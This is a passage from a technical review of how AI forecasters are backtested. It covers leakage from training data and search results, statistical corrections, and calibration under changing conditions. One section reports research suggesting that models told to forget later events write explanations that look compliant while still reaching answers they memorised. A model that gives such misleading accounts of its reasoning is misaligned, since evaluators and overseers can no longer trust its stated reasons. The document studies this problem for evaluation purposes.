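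Crane and colleagues also found signs that later quarters affect what the model recalls about earlier ones. They told it to use no data from after the quarter in question, then compared its errors with the next quarter's unexpected growth, the difference between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. Since 1990, excluding 2020, each point of unexpected growth in the next quarter was associated with an estimate for the current quarter about 0.16 points higher. They rightly call this evidence preliminary, since the relationship appears only after they control for current and past growth and for the professionals' forecast.

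The model's knowledge of when figures became public was unreliable too. For every day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked it which month's figures were the latest available for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named figures not yet released. In early January 2015, for example, it treated the December jobs report as already out, but the report came later than usual that month, on January 9.

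These errors didn't produce suspiciously good forecasts. When Crane and colleagues asked the model to forecast one quarter ahead from past dates, it was about as accurate as the professional forecasters, and often somewhat more accurate. They suggest that hazy recall both helps and hurts, because the model partly remembers the outcome but also misremembers the history it is forecasting from. A plausible backtest score therefore doesn't show that the backtest is free of leakage.

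### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy would be to tell a model to answer as if it were an earlier date and ignore everything since. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions resolved before every model's cutoff, so all nine could have learned the answers. About 275 resolved after every model's cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, ran each question three times and averaged the forecasts. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

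Without the instruction, the models scored much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference. The remaining gap in Brier score was larger for the three models trained specifically for reasoning (0.086) than for the other six (0.064).

Question difficulty explains little of the gap, since Metaculus forecasters, judged on their predictions from each question's first two weeks, scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one. This human comparison doesn't address another weakness in the design. Seen from January 2023, the answers to the older questions were at most about 15 months away, while the answers to the newer ones were more than two years away, so even a model that followed its instructions perfectly should do worse on the newer set.

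Better evidence comes from questions that fall between two models' cutoffs. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, with a September 2024 cutoff, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 against DeepSeek's 0.23. Each model's score also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Question difficulty and time since January 2023 would not produce jumps at two different dates.

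Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reveal the leak. Under the instruction, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no reference to later events. One of the questions was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that such ceasefires are relatively rare, suggested a starting point of 10–20%, and forecast 4%. There was no ceasefire. A careful human might also have forecast 4%, and we can't tell from the explanation whether the model did so because it knew the outcome.

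Li, Wang and colleagues think that training models to reason teaches them to write explanations that look compliant while still reaching the memorised answer. They didn't test this, and the reasoning models may instead have memorised more. Either way, instructing a model changes its output without undoing its training. The model also can't reliably sort what it knows by date because, as Crane and colleagues point out, much of its training text has no clear date.

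Eliseev and Seleznev found the same problem in economic forecasts. One of their prompts sets the date as May 15, 2005, gives current growth, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate of 3.0%, and forbids any other knowledge from after May 2002. Asked for the rate a year later, the model Kimi K2 correctly answered 5.0%. Its explanation cited only the 1990s and assumed a quarter-point rise at each of the next eight meetings. Because this might be sound reasoning, the researchers run such prompts many times, then repeat them with only the stated date changed, to one far beyond the model's release. A model that uses only the permitted information should produce the same spread of forecasts for both dates, but none of the models they tested did. Failing the test casts doubt on a backtest but does not prove that the model remembered the outcome. A forecaster with no knowledge of the outcome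 might also answer differently on learning that decades had passed, since the Fed might no longer behave as it did.

The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, the subject where political regime changes would appear. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, it closed only 33% of the gap on those questions, compared with 91% on business questions, probably because the press covers elections and wars so heavily.

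### Cutoffs that aren't exact

Using only events from after the cutoff removes most memorised answers, if the cutoff is right. OpenAI's stated cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is October 2023. Paleka and colleagues asked the model when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. After they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered November 15 in San Francisco. The meeting was not publicly announced until November 8. Paleka and colleagues concede that the model could have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. They recommend leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the events used for testing. The only strict limit is the release date, since most developers don't change a model's weights afterwards.

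The instructions that a company places before every conversation can also contain facts from after a model's cutoff. In 2025, the instructions in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on January 20, 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. In a backtest on American politics, that sentence would give a forecaster the result of the 2024 presidential election. The risk is mainly to tests run through such an app, because developers who call a model directly write these instructions themselves.

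Even a model that remembered no outcomes would have an advantage on questions dated before its training cutoff, which Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. It has absorbed far more of the period's policy debates, company statements and medical reports than any prompt supplies. The model has less of this background for dates near its cutoff, and none for dates after it. Crane and colleagues found that Claude's errors on most of the four economic series roughly doubled as the cutoff approached, possibly because books and academic papers about a period appear months or years later. In real use, a model always forecasts after its cutoff and depends on its search tool for recent background, including any change in conditions since then.

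### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The question has an answer because she died in September 2022. A yes could not have been confirmed until April 2026, when she would have turned 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025, and that every question in it already has an answer, can therefore deduce that the answer is no.

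Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, PROPHET, at least 10% of questions were trivial for the same reason. Suppose a system would average a Brier score of 0.18 on both the giveaway questions and the rest. Answering the giveaway 10% perfectly instead would improve its overall score by 0.018, nearly the difference between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in autumn 2025. A system gains this only if it makes the deduction, and Paleka and colleagues don't show that existing systems do.

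Questions that give away their own answers are often about sudden change. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" could enter a dataset of questions resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. Testers can avoid this by accepting a question only if they could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the cutoff date, but that rule excludes most long-horizon questions.

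Writing questions afterwards from news reports introduces a different bias, because the news mostly reports things that happened. A report that schools closed in Nevada leads to a question about school closures there, but nobody writes an article about schools staying open in Washington. The questions can also be so specific that no forecaster would have thought to ask them beforehand. One in Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates questions from daily news, asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A forecaster who knows where the questions come from should lean towards yes.

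Backtests built from news articles also underrepresent companies and institutions that disappeared during the test period. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a question generator working from later articles won't produce a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 might well have had to estimate that revenue, and the right answer was zero.

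### Search results from the future

When developers test AI forecasters on past questions, they usually filter search results by date to keep out later information, but a page with an old date can contain newer information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran Google searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the date limit set to the day each question opened. For 41% of the questions, Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer.

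One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The date-limited search returned a missile database that was first published in 2017 but updated with new launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article beside which the website had since added a list of related stories, including one about a launch in December 2023. For a question about whether another country would join NATO, the search found a page with a last-updated date of 2020 and a passage about Finland joining in 2023. A developer who also checked the dates on the pages would still have let this one through.

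An article can reveal the answer to a past question even by not mentioning an event. For a 2021 question on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, a search returned a CNN timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) describes a similar problem with sports sites that publish a preview of a game and later replace it with the final score under the original date. Leakage also increases with the age of the question. El Lahib and colleagues found information from after the date limit on about 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for 2025. Websites have had longer to update the older pages. Extending a backtest further back to include more regimes will therefore bring in more contaminated pages, as well as more events that the model has memorised.

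A search engine's ranking can leak the future even when every page it returns was written before the cutoff date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got prominent results about US politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected the date with that subject before the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. A search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, though Hamas didn't attack Israel on that date until 2023. For comparison, they searched for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, and the results didn't mention the battle. They present the first two searches as likely but unproven cases of leakage, because nobody can rerun the search engine as it was then.

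A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The laboratory would probably have ranked lower in 2018, since Wuhan is a city of more than ten million people with universities, car factories and a steel industry. In a backtest that asks about the risks of the next two years, this ranking would give the forecaster a hint about the pandemic, even though the pages are correctly dated and unaltered. A filter that removes pages containing later facts wouldn't catch it, because these pages contain none.

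## Can leakage be measured and removed?

Developers usually check a backtest for leakage by comparing the model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. If it did much better on the older questions, they suspect that it remembered the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports this kind of comparison for models that could not have remembered any of the answers, and most of them still looked contaminated.

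### Clean models that fail the check

Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, only on ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its Brier score with the crowd's in each. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Those differences are two to three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in autumn 2025.

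The probable cause is that a model has more information about times close to its cutoff, and that information goes stale as the questions move further away. Zhang and Stadie call this recency, and it is a legitimate advantage. In an ordinary backtest, a model may have both memorised answers and fresher background information for questions before its cutoff, and comparing scores doesn't separate the two. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to the same period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The questions may also have changed over the longer periods, so this doesn't prove that staleness caused the original gaps, but neither explanation involves leakage.

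Zhang and Stadie also prove that collecting more scores can't solve the problem. Let m be a model's average Brier score on questions from before its cutoff, m₀ the score it would have got from legitimate knowledge alone, and L the improvement due to leakage:

m = m₀ − L, with L ≥ 0

Leakage lowers a model's Brier score by an amount L, from m₀ to the measured score m. On questions resolved after the training cutoff, L is zero, so testers can observe m₀. On earlier questions they observe only m. If nothing limits how the model's legitimate knowledge varies over time, m₀ on those earlier questions could be anything from m to 1, the worst possible Brier score, and L could be anything from 0 to 1 − m.

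For a model that scores 0.12, that range runs from 0 to 0.88. The upper end is unrealistic, because answering 50% every time scores 0.25. But even if we assume that the model would score no worse than 0.25 without leakage, leakage could account for anything from none to all of its 0.13 advantage. Scoring another thousand questions would make the 0.12 more precise without narrowing the range. For the same reason, similar scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage. The earlier questions may have been harder, and memory may have made up the difference.

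### How much a partial memory is worth

The effect of leakage on a single forecast is easier to calculate. Suppose the honest forecast is p and the outcome y is 1 or 0. Leaked information pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

leaked forecast = p + w(y − p)

The remaining error is (1 − w)(p − y). If b is the honest Brier score, (p − y)², the leaked forecast scores (1 − w)²b, and the saving is

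b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²)

At w = 0.5 the bracket is 0.75, so a forecast that moves halfway to the truth gets three-quarters of the benefit of moving all the way. At w = 0.3, a forecast that moves 30% of the way gets about half.

The reduction in Brier score is proportional to b, which is large only when the honest forecast was badly wrong. Take two events that both happened, with w = 0.5. If the honest forecast was 20%, leakage raises it to 60% and the score falls by 0.48, from 0.64 to 0.16. If the honest forecast was 90%, leakage raises it to 95% and the score falls by 0.0075, from 0.01 to 0.0025. The first reduction is 64 times the second. In a test with five surprises like the first event and 95 expected events like the second, the five surprises would account for 77% of the total reduction.

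Backtests therefore probably overstate a model's accuracy most on surprising events, and regime changes are among the most surprising. Regime changes also get heavy press coverage, which should raise w. Another of Zhang and Stadie's proofs supports this inference without using the formula. For an ideal learner that extracts everything from the leaked text, the inflation equals the variance of the changes that the text makes to its forecasts. That variance is large in volatile periods and close to zero in stable ones.

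The formula assumes that leakage pulls forecasts towards the truth, which excludes leaked information that misleads. Crane and colleagues found, however, that models can misremember history. To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie planted leakage themselves. They continued training two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on text that included machine-written news reports about 988 ForecastBench questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that the reports stated the outcomes for one and omitted them for the other. The number of reports per question varied at random from zero to 64. One report improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. Questions with no reports showed no gain.

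With 64 reports, the gain was 0.010 on the fifth of questions where the clean copy did best and 0.128 on the fifth where it did worst. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of the ten groups tested. They were furthest off on the worst fifth, where the model absorbed much less of the leaked information than the formula assumed, with w at about 0.16 compared with roughly 0.5 on the easier questions.

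Sorting questions by the clean copy's own errors could exaggerate the pattern. When Zhang and Stadie sorted them by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, the gain was similar in all three groups (0.068, 0.068 and 0.053). Crowd uncertainty is an imperfect measure of surprise, since an event the crowd gave a 5% chance is very surprising when it happens, even though the crowd was fairly certain. Still, the results suggest that the 64-fold ratio is too high. If w is only 0.16 for the surprising event, leakage reduces the error on it by 0.19, which is still 25 times the reduction for the expected event.

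### Two ways to estimate the leak

Scores alone can't separate leakage from recency, so a correction needs information from outside the backtest, which a known training cutoff can supply. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, but memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so the size of a sudden drop in accuracy there measures the leakage. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. Li and colleagues found such drops in two models at their own cutoffs.

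The method assumes that the published cutoff is right and that, without leakage, the model's score would not jump on that date. It also measures leakage only just before the cutoff, so a jump in December 2025 doesn't show how much leakage affects questions about 2008. The jump can also understate leakage, because little training text describes outcomes from the last weeks before a cutoff, and because some questions that resolve shortly afterwards, such as an election with a runaway favourite, are nearly settled beforehand.

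Difference-in-differences estimates leakage by comparing the model with a control whose training ended before any of the test events. Suppose the model scores 0.13 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.19 on later ones, where lower is better, while the control scores 0.17 and 0.20 on the same questions. The model's score worsened by 0.06 and the control's by 0.03. The difference of 0.03 is the estimated leakage, and adding it to the model's pre-cutoff score gives a corrected backtest score of 0.16.

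The control can be a worse forecaster overall, but without leakage its score must change over time by the same amount as the tested model's. A very weak control breaks this assumption because it has little recent knowledge to lose. Zhang and Stadie estimated a leak of 0.020 for Qwen3.5-35B with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, though neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. A backtest of the 2008 crisis would need a control whose training ended before 2008, and no model of comparable ability meets that condition.

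In the test with planted leakage, the jump method located the leak correctly. The contaminated copy's score jumped by 0.052 at the pretend cutoff, and the clean copy's by 0.012. There was no significant jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. But the contaminated copy's jump was larger than the true average gain on the questions with planted reports, which was 0.024.

Part of the excess came from a change in the base rate. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, the contaminated copy learned to lean towards No on every question. Before the pretended cutoff, fewer than one question in five resolved Yes, so the lean barely worsened its score. Afterwards, more than a third did, and the lean worsened the score by 0.028. The jump therefore included harm to later forecasts as well as improvement in earlier ones.

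### Mostly null results on current models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. None had a significant jump at its own cutoff when measured against two models with later cutoffs. In a separate test with GPT-5 as the control, they compared five models' scores on questions from before and after July 2025. All five scored better on the older questions, by 0.006 to 0.060, but none showed significant leakage after the correction.

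These null results are only weak evidence that there was no leakage. The jump test could reliably detect only leaks larger than 0.053 to 0.111, depending on the model, and the control comparison only those above 0.046 to 0.098. Neither could reliably detect a leak of 0.03, which is enough to change a ranking. The documented cutoff for Qwen3.5-35B is just "2026", so it may have memorised answers on both sides of July 2025, and the comparison would miss a leak of equal size on each side. Li and colleagues found much larger jumps, but they used other questions and did not measure scores against the crowd's, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

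The one positive result was for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models made live, which can't contain leaked answers. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's forecasts on past questions with the live ones from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the method also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff. Still, the GPT-5.5 drop is larger than any of those jumps, and it occurs at the cutoff, where leakage would produce one.

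The jump test can find a large leak. Other researchers had already documented contamination in programming problems. On these problems, GPT-4o's success rate fell 9.0 percentage points more than the controls' at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points more. Neither model had a significant jump at any other date tested.

### Models trained only on the past

A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before a given date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. They then taught each model to follow instructions using examples built only from words in that year's documents and a short list of function words, because examples written by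 a modern model could introduce later knowledge.

The models rated 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the leak-free test, a model whose training data ended the year before rated each year's headlines. Buying on good news and selling on bad earned an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.20 (the average return divided by its volatility). When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, including those whose aftermath could have been in its training data, the ratio rose to 3.65. The comparison shows that headlines help predict returns without leakage and that leakage inflates the result. It doesn't measure how much leakage inflates the accuracy of forecasts of wars or elections.

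Training models only on text from before a set date has so far made them less capable. The instruction-trained 2024 version of DatedGPT scored 24% on MMLU, a four-option exam in academic subjects, which is about what guessing would give. Ordinary models of its size did no better, which suggests that the problem is scale more than the date limit. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) by training larger dated models, with up to 4 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension, up from 48.9% for ChronoGPT, an earlier dated model with 1.5 billion parameters. Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted Google model of the same size as theirs, averaged 69.2%.

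Kelly and colleagues understate the loss in performance from removing leakage, which they conclude is very small. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, their model scored 54% and Gemma 82%, and Gemma is much smaller than the systems that match superforecasters. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) more cautiously describes the accuracy of such models as a lower bound on what is predictable without leakage. If a small model limited to text from before 2008 failed to foresee the financial crisis, we could infer little about how a current system with the same information would have done.

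For earlier periods, the shortage of text is harder to solve with money. The web collection that Kelly and colleagues used begins in 2013. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gathered 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, about a twentieth of what Kelly and colleagues used. Their 7.24-billion-parameter model chose the right ending for 36% of short passages in a standard test where guessing gets 25%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, got 66%, though part of the gap is because the test is in modern English.

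Even scans of old books leak later information, because they contain library stamps and catalogue notes added long after publication. Luo and colleagues removed what they could find but don't claim to have removed everything. They also cite a larger model with a 1930 cutoff that could name who was US president in 1936.

### Checking the date of every claim

Testers who want to keep using a powerful model can check its reasoning for leaked information instead. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) built TimeSPEC to do this in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. The model searches with a date limit and drafts a forecast with reasons. A supervising step splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each first became public. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again with different queries, and the supervising step repeats the check. The final step receives only the question and the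 claims that passed.

To measure leakage, researchers estimated how much each claim moved the forecast by rerunning it with different subsets of claims visible. They then calculated the share of total influence that came from leaked claims, meaning those dated after the pretended forecast date. On 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, leaked claims had 13.1% of the influence for Qwen3.5-35B, 8.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 when only date-limited search was used. TimeSPEC reduced these shares to 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.8%, respectively, while average Brier scores worsened by 0.015, 0.004 and 0.003.

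The drop in score was much larger on a task built around a shock. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B to imagine it was December 1, 2019, and to rank five companies in one sector by share returns over the next six months. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the model scored 0.704 when told only to respect the date. With TimeSPEC it scored 0.613, losing almost half of its advantage over chance. On Supreme Court cases, where earlier rulings provide plenty of legitimate evidence, the score hardly changed (0.815 and 0.818).

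Zhang and colleagues present 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before Covid-19, but that figure may still include hindsight. Leaked claims kept 12% of the influence, and date checks can't catch a biased selection of old facts. A model trained on data from the pandemic could rank an online retailer above a cruise line, citing the retailer's growth and the cruise line's debts. Both facts were public in November 2019, so they would pass a date check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system blocks the model's memory of later events but doesn't remove it.

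### An audit of cancer-trial forecasts

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, examined how much of a strong backtest result remains after a researcher checks the inputs, the model's memory and the dates of the outcomes. She asked four models whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would finish or stop early. Her main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen completed trial received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.923, compared with 0.5 for chance.

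One input leaked part of the answer, because the trial registry lists the number of patients enrolled, and for a trial that stopped early this is the number who had joined by then. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment, without any model, had an AUC of 0.755. Planned enrolment alone, which a forecaster would have known at the start, had an AUC of 0.455. Withholding the enrolment figure lowered Claude's AUC only to 0.899.

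The models also recognised many of the trials. Fezzi removed each trial's title, identifier and enrolment and asked which trial it was. Claude returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of them, GPT-5.5 for 63%, and the other two models for 43% and 46%. Gao and colleagues warn that models can still draw on memory through subtler cues when a prompt hides names, and here the trial's design was enough to identify it. Ranking trials well also didn't guarantee usable probabilities. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 from giving every trial the historical completion rate.

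Comparing performance on older and newer trials, a common test for memorisation, would have missed all this. Without enrolment, Claude did almost as well on trials whose results appeared from 2025 onwards (0.886) as on those with results posted by 2022 (0.915). This small gap doesn't rule out memorisation, because all the trials had reached their main completion date before Claude's cutoff. The model could have read about even the newest ones, and it named 66% of them.

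Fezzi then found 136 trials whose final status the registry first recorded after GPT-5.5's cutoff of December 1, 2025. Claude's AUC fell from 0.899 to 0.722 and GPT-5.5's from 0.844 to 0.647. The other two models' results were no longer distinguishable from chance. Performance may have fallen because the models could no longer rely on memory or because these trials were harder to forecast.

Claude's later cutoff, June 2026, allowed a further check. Claude led GPT-5.5 by 0.010 on 93 trials that ended between the two cutoffs, which only Claude could have read about, and by 0.237 on 43 trials that ended from July 2026 onwards, which neither could have read about. If memory explained Claude's advantage, its lead should have been larger on the 93 trials. But only nine of the 43 trials stopped early, most of them for reasons such as funding or sponsors' decisions, so the comparison is weak evidence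 about either model's skill.

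## How does a calibrated forecaster become miscalibrated when conditions change?

Suppose a live test with no leakage shows that when an AI forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, the event happens 10% of the time. This result depends on both the forecaster and the events in the test. If such events become more common and the forecaster still answers 10%, it is miscalibrated, even though its software hasn't changed. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, call calibration "local to a distribution", meaning that it holds for a particular population of cases and isn't a fixed property of a model. They study language models that grade other models' answers, but the point applies to any source of probabilities.

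Calibration can fail because of a change in the mix of questions, the base rate, or the link between evidence and outcomes. These failures need different remedies, and a worse Brier score isn't enough to identify which one has happened.

### A different mix of questions

A forecaster can be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another, so that the errors cancel. Murphy found that one model on ForecastBench was usually overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics.

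Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of many market events and many economic events, and 70% of the market events and 90% of the economic ones happen. If the test has equal numbers of each, 80% happen overall and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. If three-quarters of next season's questions are about markets, only 75% happen. A war or a financial crisis can shift the mix in this way because people start asking about different things.

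Testers can see this change before any question resolves. If each kind of event still happens as often as before, they can reweight the old results to match the new mix, which gives 75% in the example. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this result. The method fails when the old record contains few or no questions of the kind people now ask.

### A different base rate

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to every event of some type, and 10% of them happen. If conditions change and 25% happen, a forecaster that still answers 10% is miscalibrated. For a forecast p and a true rate q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term measures the difficulty of the questions, and the second measures the miscalibration.

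| Forecast | True rate | Difficulty | Miscalibration | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.0225 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |

The score rises by 0.12, but 0.0975 of that is because events with a 25% chance are harder to predict than events with a 10% chance. Even a forecaster who learned the new rate immediately would score 0.1875, about twice the earlier score. A worse score after a change is therefore not proof of miscalibration.

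A forecaster's Brier score can improve while its calibration gets worse. If an event's frequency falls from 25% to 10% and the forecaster keeps predicting 25%, its expected score improves from 0.1875 to 0.1125, even though every forecast is now 15 points too high.

Most forecasters give different events different probabilities, so a change in the base rate affects each forecast by a different amount. If the evidence that precedes events and non-events looks the same as before, Bayes' rule corrects each forecast by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. Here that ratio is (0.25/0.75) ÷ (0.10/0.90), or 3. A forecast of 10% becomes 25%, 2% becomes about 6%, and 40% becomes 67%. The correction is easy once the forecaster knows the new rate, but forecasters usually learn it only by watching events happen.

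Fezzi's audit of cancer-trial forecasts shows the effect of the base rate in real data by scoring the same forecasts under several definitions of the outcome. Under one definition, 94.1% of the test trials counted as completed, and none of the four language models' original forecasts beat a constant forecast, which scored 0.057. After Platt scaling, all four did, with scores from 0.041 to 0.055. Under another definition, Claude beat the constant forecast without recalibration, while the other three beat it only after recalibration. The models ranked in the same order by discrimination under every definition.

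### A different link between evidence and outcomes

The link between evidence and outcomes can change while the base rate stays the same. Suppose a forecaster gives candidates who lead in the polls an 80% chance of winning and those who trail a 20% chance, and candidates win at those rates. Then one party's supporters stop answering pollsters, and leading candidates win only half the time. Half of all candidates still win, but the forecaster's expected Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.34.

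Half of that increase, 0.09, is miscalibration, which recalibration could remove by moving every forecast to 50%. The other 0.09 is lost discrimination, because the polls no longer separate winners from losers. To recover it, the forecaster needs different evidence.

This change is also the hardest to detect early. Just after a change, a forecaster can see new questions and evidence but no new outcomes. Afrin and Shihab prove that without further assumptions no method can guarantee calibration from old results and new, unresolved cases. For example, two worlds could have identical questions and evidence, but events of a certain kind now happen 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any single forecast would be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of these worlds, and the forecaster can't yet tell which one is real.

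### Calibrated on average and wrong in every regime

Suppose a forecaster always gives a type of event a 30% chance, over a record split equally between a calm regime and a turbulent one. The events happen 10% of the time in the calm regime and 50% of the time in the turbulent one. Over the whole record 30% happen, so the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are 20 points too high in the calm regime and 20 points too low in the turbulent one. Its Brier score is 0.21, while a forecaster that always knew the current rate would score 0.17.

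Testers can find this error by dividing the record at the right date, but they have to know that date. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a review of the theory, give an example in which two dry days always follow two wet ones, and two wet days always follow two dry ones. A forecaster who gives rain a 50% chance every day is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days. Testers would find the error by grouping days according to the weather on the previous two, because it always rains after two dry days.

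Averaging past results also gives old conditions as much weight as current ones. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and answering questions about the news, and then tried to predict each model's score in the next year. Their average error was about a third lower when they used only the latest year's score than when they averaged the scores from all earlier years. They measured accuracy on those tasks, not the calibration of forecasts, but the result suggests that old test scores become less informative even without a dramatic change.

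### Corrections carried over from the old regime

A correction that makes forecasts accurate under one set of conditions can make them inaccurate under another. Suppose that, in a calm period, events a forecaster put at 10% happened only 2% of the time. The √3 adjustment that Alur and colleagues used would fix this by lowering 10% to about 2%. If conditions change and these events start to happen 10% of the time, the uncorrected forecast becomes accurate and the corrected one is much too low. An insurer who set premiums from the corrected forecast would then charge about a fifth of the expected loss.

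A correction with more freedom to fit past errors can lose more of its benefit on new questions. Alur and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never slopes downwards. It improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1097 when fitted to the benchmark's own questions, but only to 0.1134 when fitted to an older, separate set. It therefore kept about a seventh of its gain, whereas Platt scaling kept about half.

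Platt scaling, which had improved forecasts in the earlier test, made them worse in later work from the same laboratory. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, using ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Both the questions and the forecaster differ from the earlier test, so we can't attribute the result to changed conditions. The newer model may hedge less.

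Afrin and Shihab saw the same problem when they moved corrections between tasks such as mathematics and summarization. Platt scaling fitted on one task did harm in 34% of transfers to another. A simpler correction fitted on 16 graded answers from the new task did harm in 9%. A change of task is more abrupt than most changes in the world, and most of the models they tested were small, so these rates may not apply to AI forecasters.

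### What search can update

A language model learns how often things happen, and what usually follows what, from text written before its training cutoff. Thomas and colleagues measured how quickly such knowledge ages by training small models on web text from a single year and testing how well they predicted text from other years. The models did worse as the gap between the years widened, and they did worse when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. AI forecasters always face the harder case, because they predict events that come after their training data.

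Search can make forecasts much more accurate by supplying newer facts. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues tested their system on live prediction-market questions without letting it see market prices. On the 64 questions that resolved within days, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Answering 50% every time would have scored better than the system did without search, so without search it was often confidently wrong.

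Search finds new facts more easily than new relationships. For example, a search may show that a government has postponed an election, but the model must still estimate how often governments that do this lose power, and most of the cases it learned from predate its cutoff. Search can correct that estimate only if enough new cases have occurred and somebody has written about the pattern. Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that language models revise their forecasts conservatively and inconsistently when given information from after their cutoff.

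A forecaster can also update by using a market price, because traders may already have responded to a change. In tests by Alur and colleagues, adding the price to the prompt improved the score of a model without search from 0.116 to 0.103. But a system that relies on the price also repeats the market's errors, and Xu and colleagues list the causes of such errors as including thin trading and herding, in which traders copy one another.

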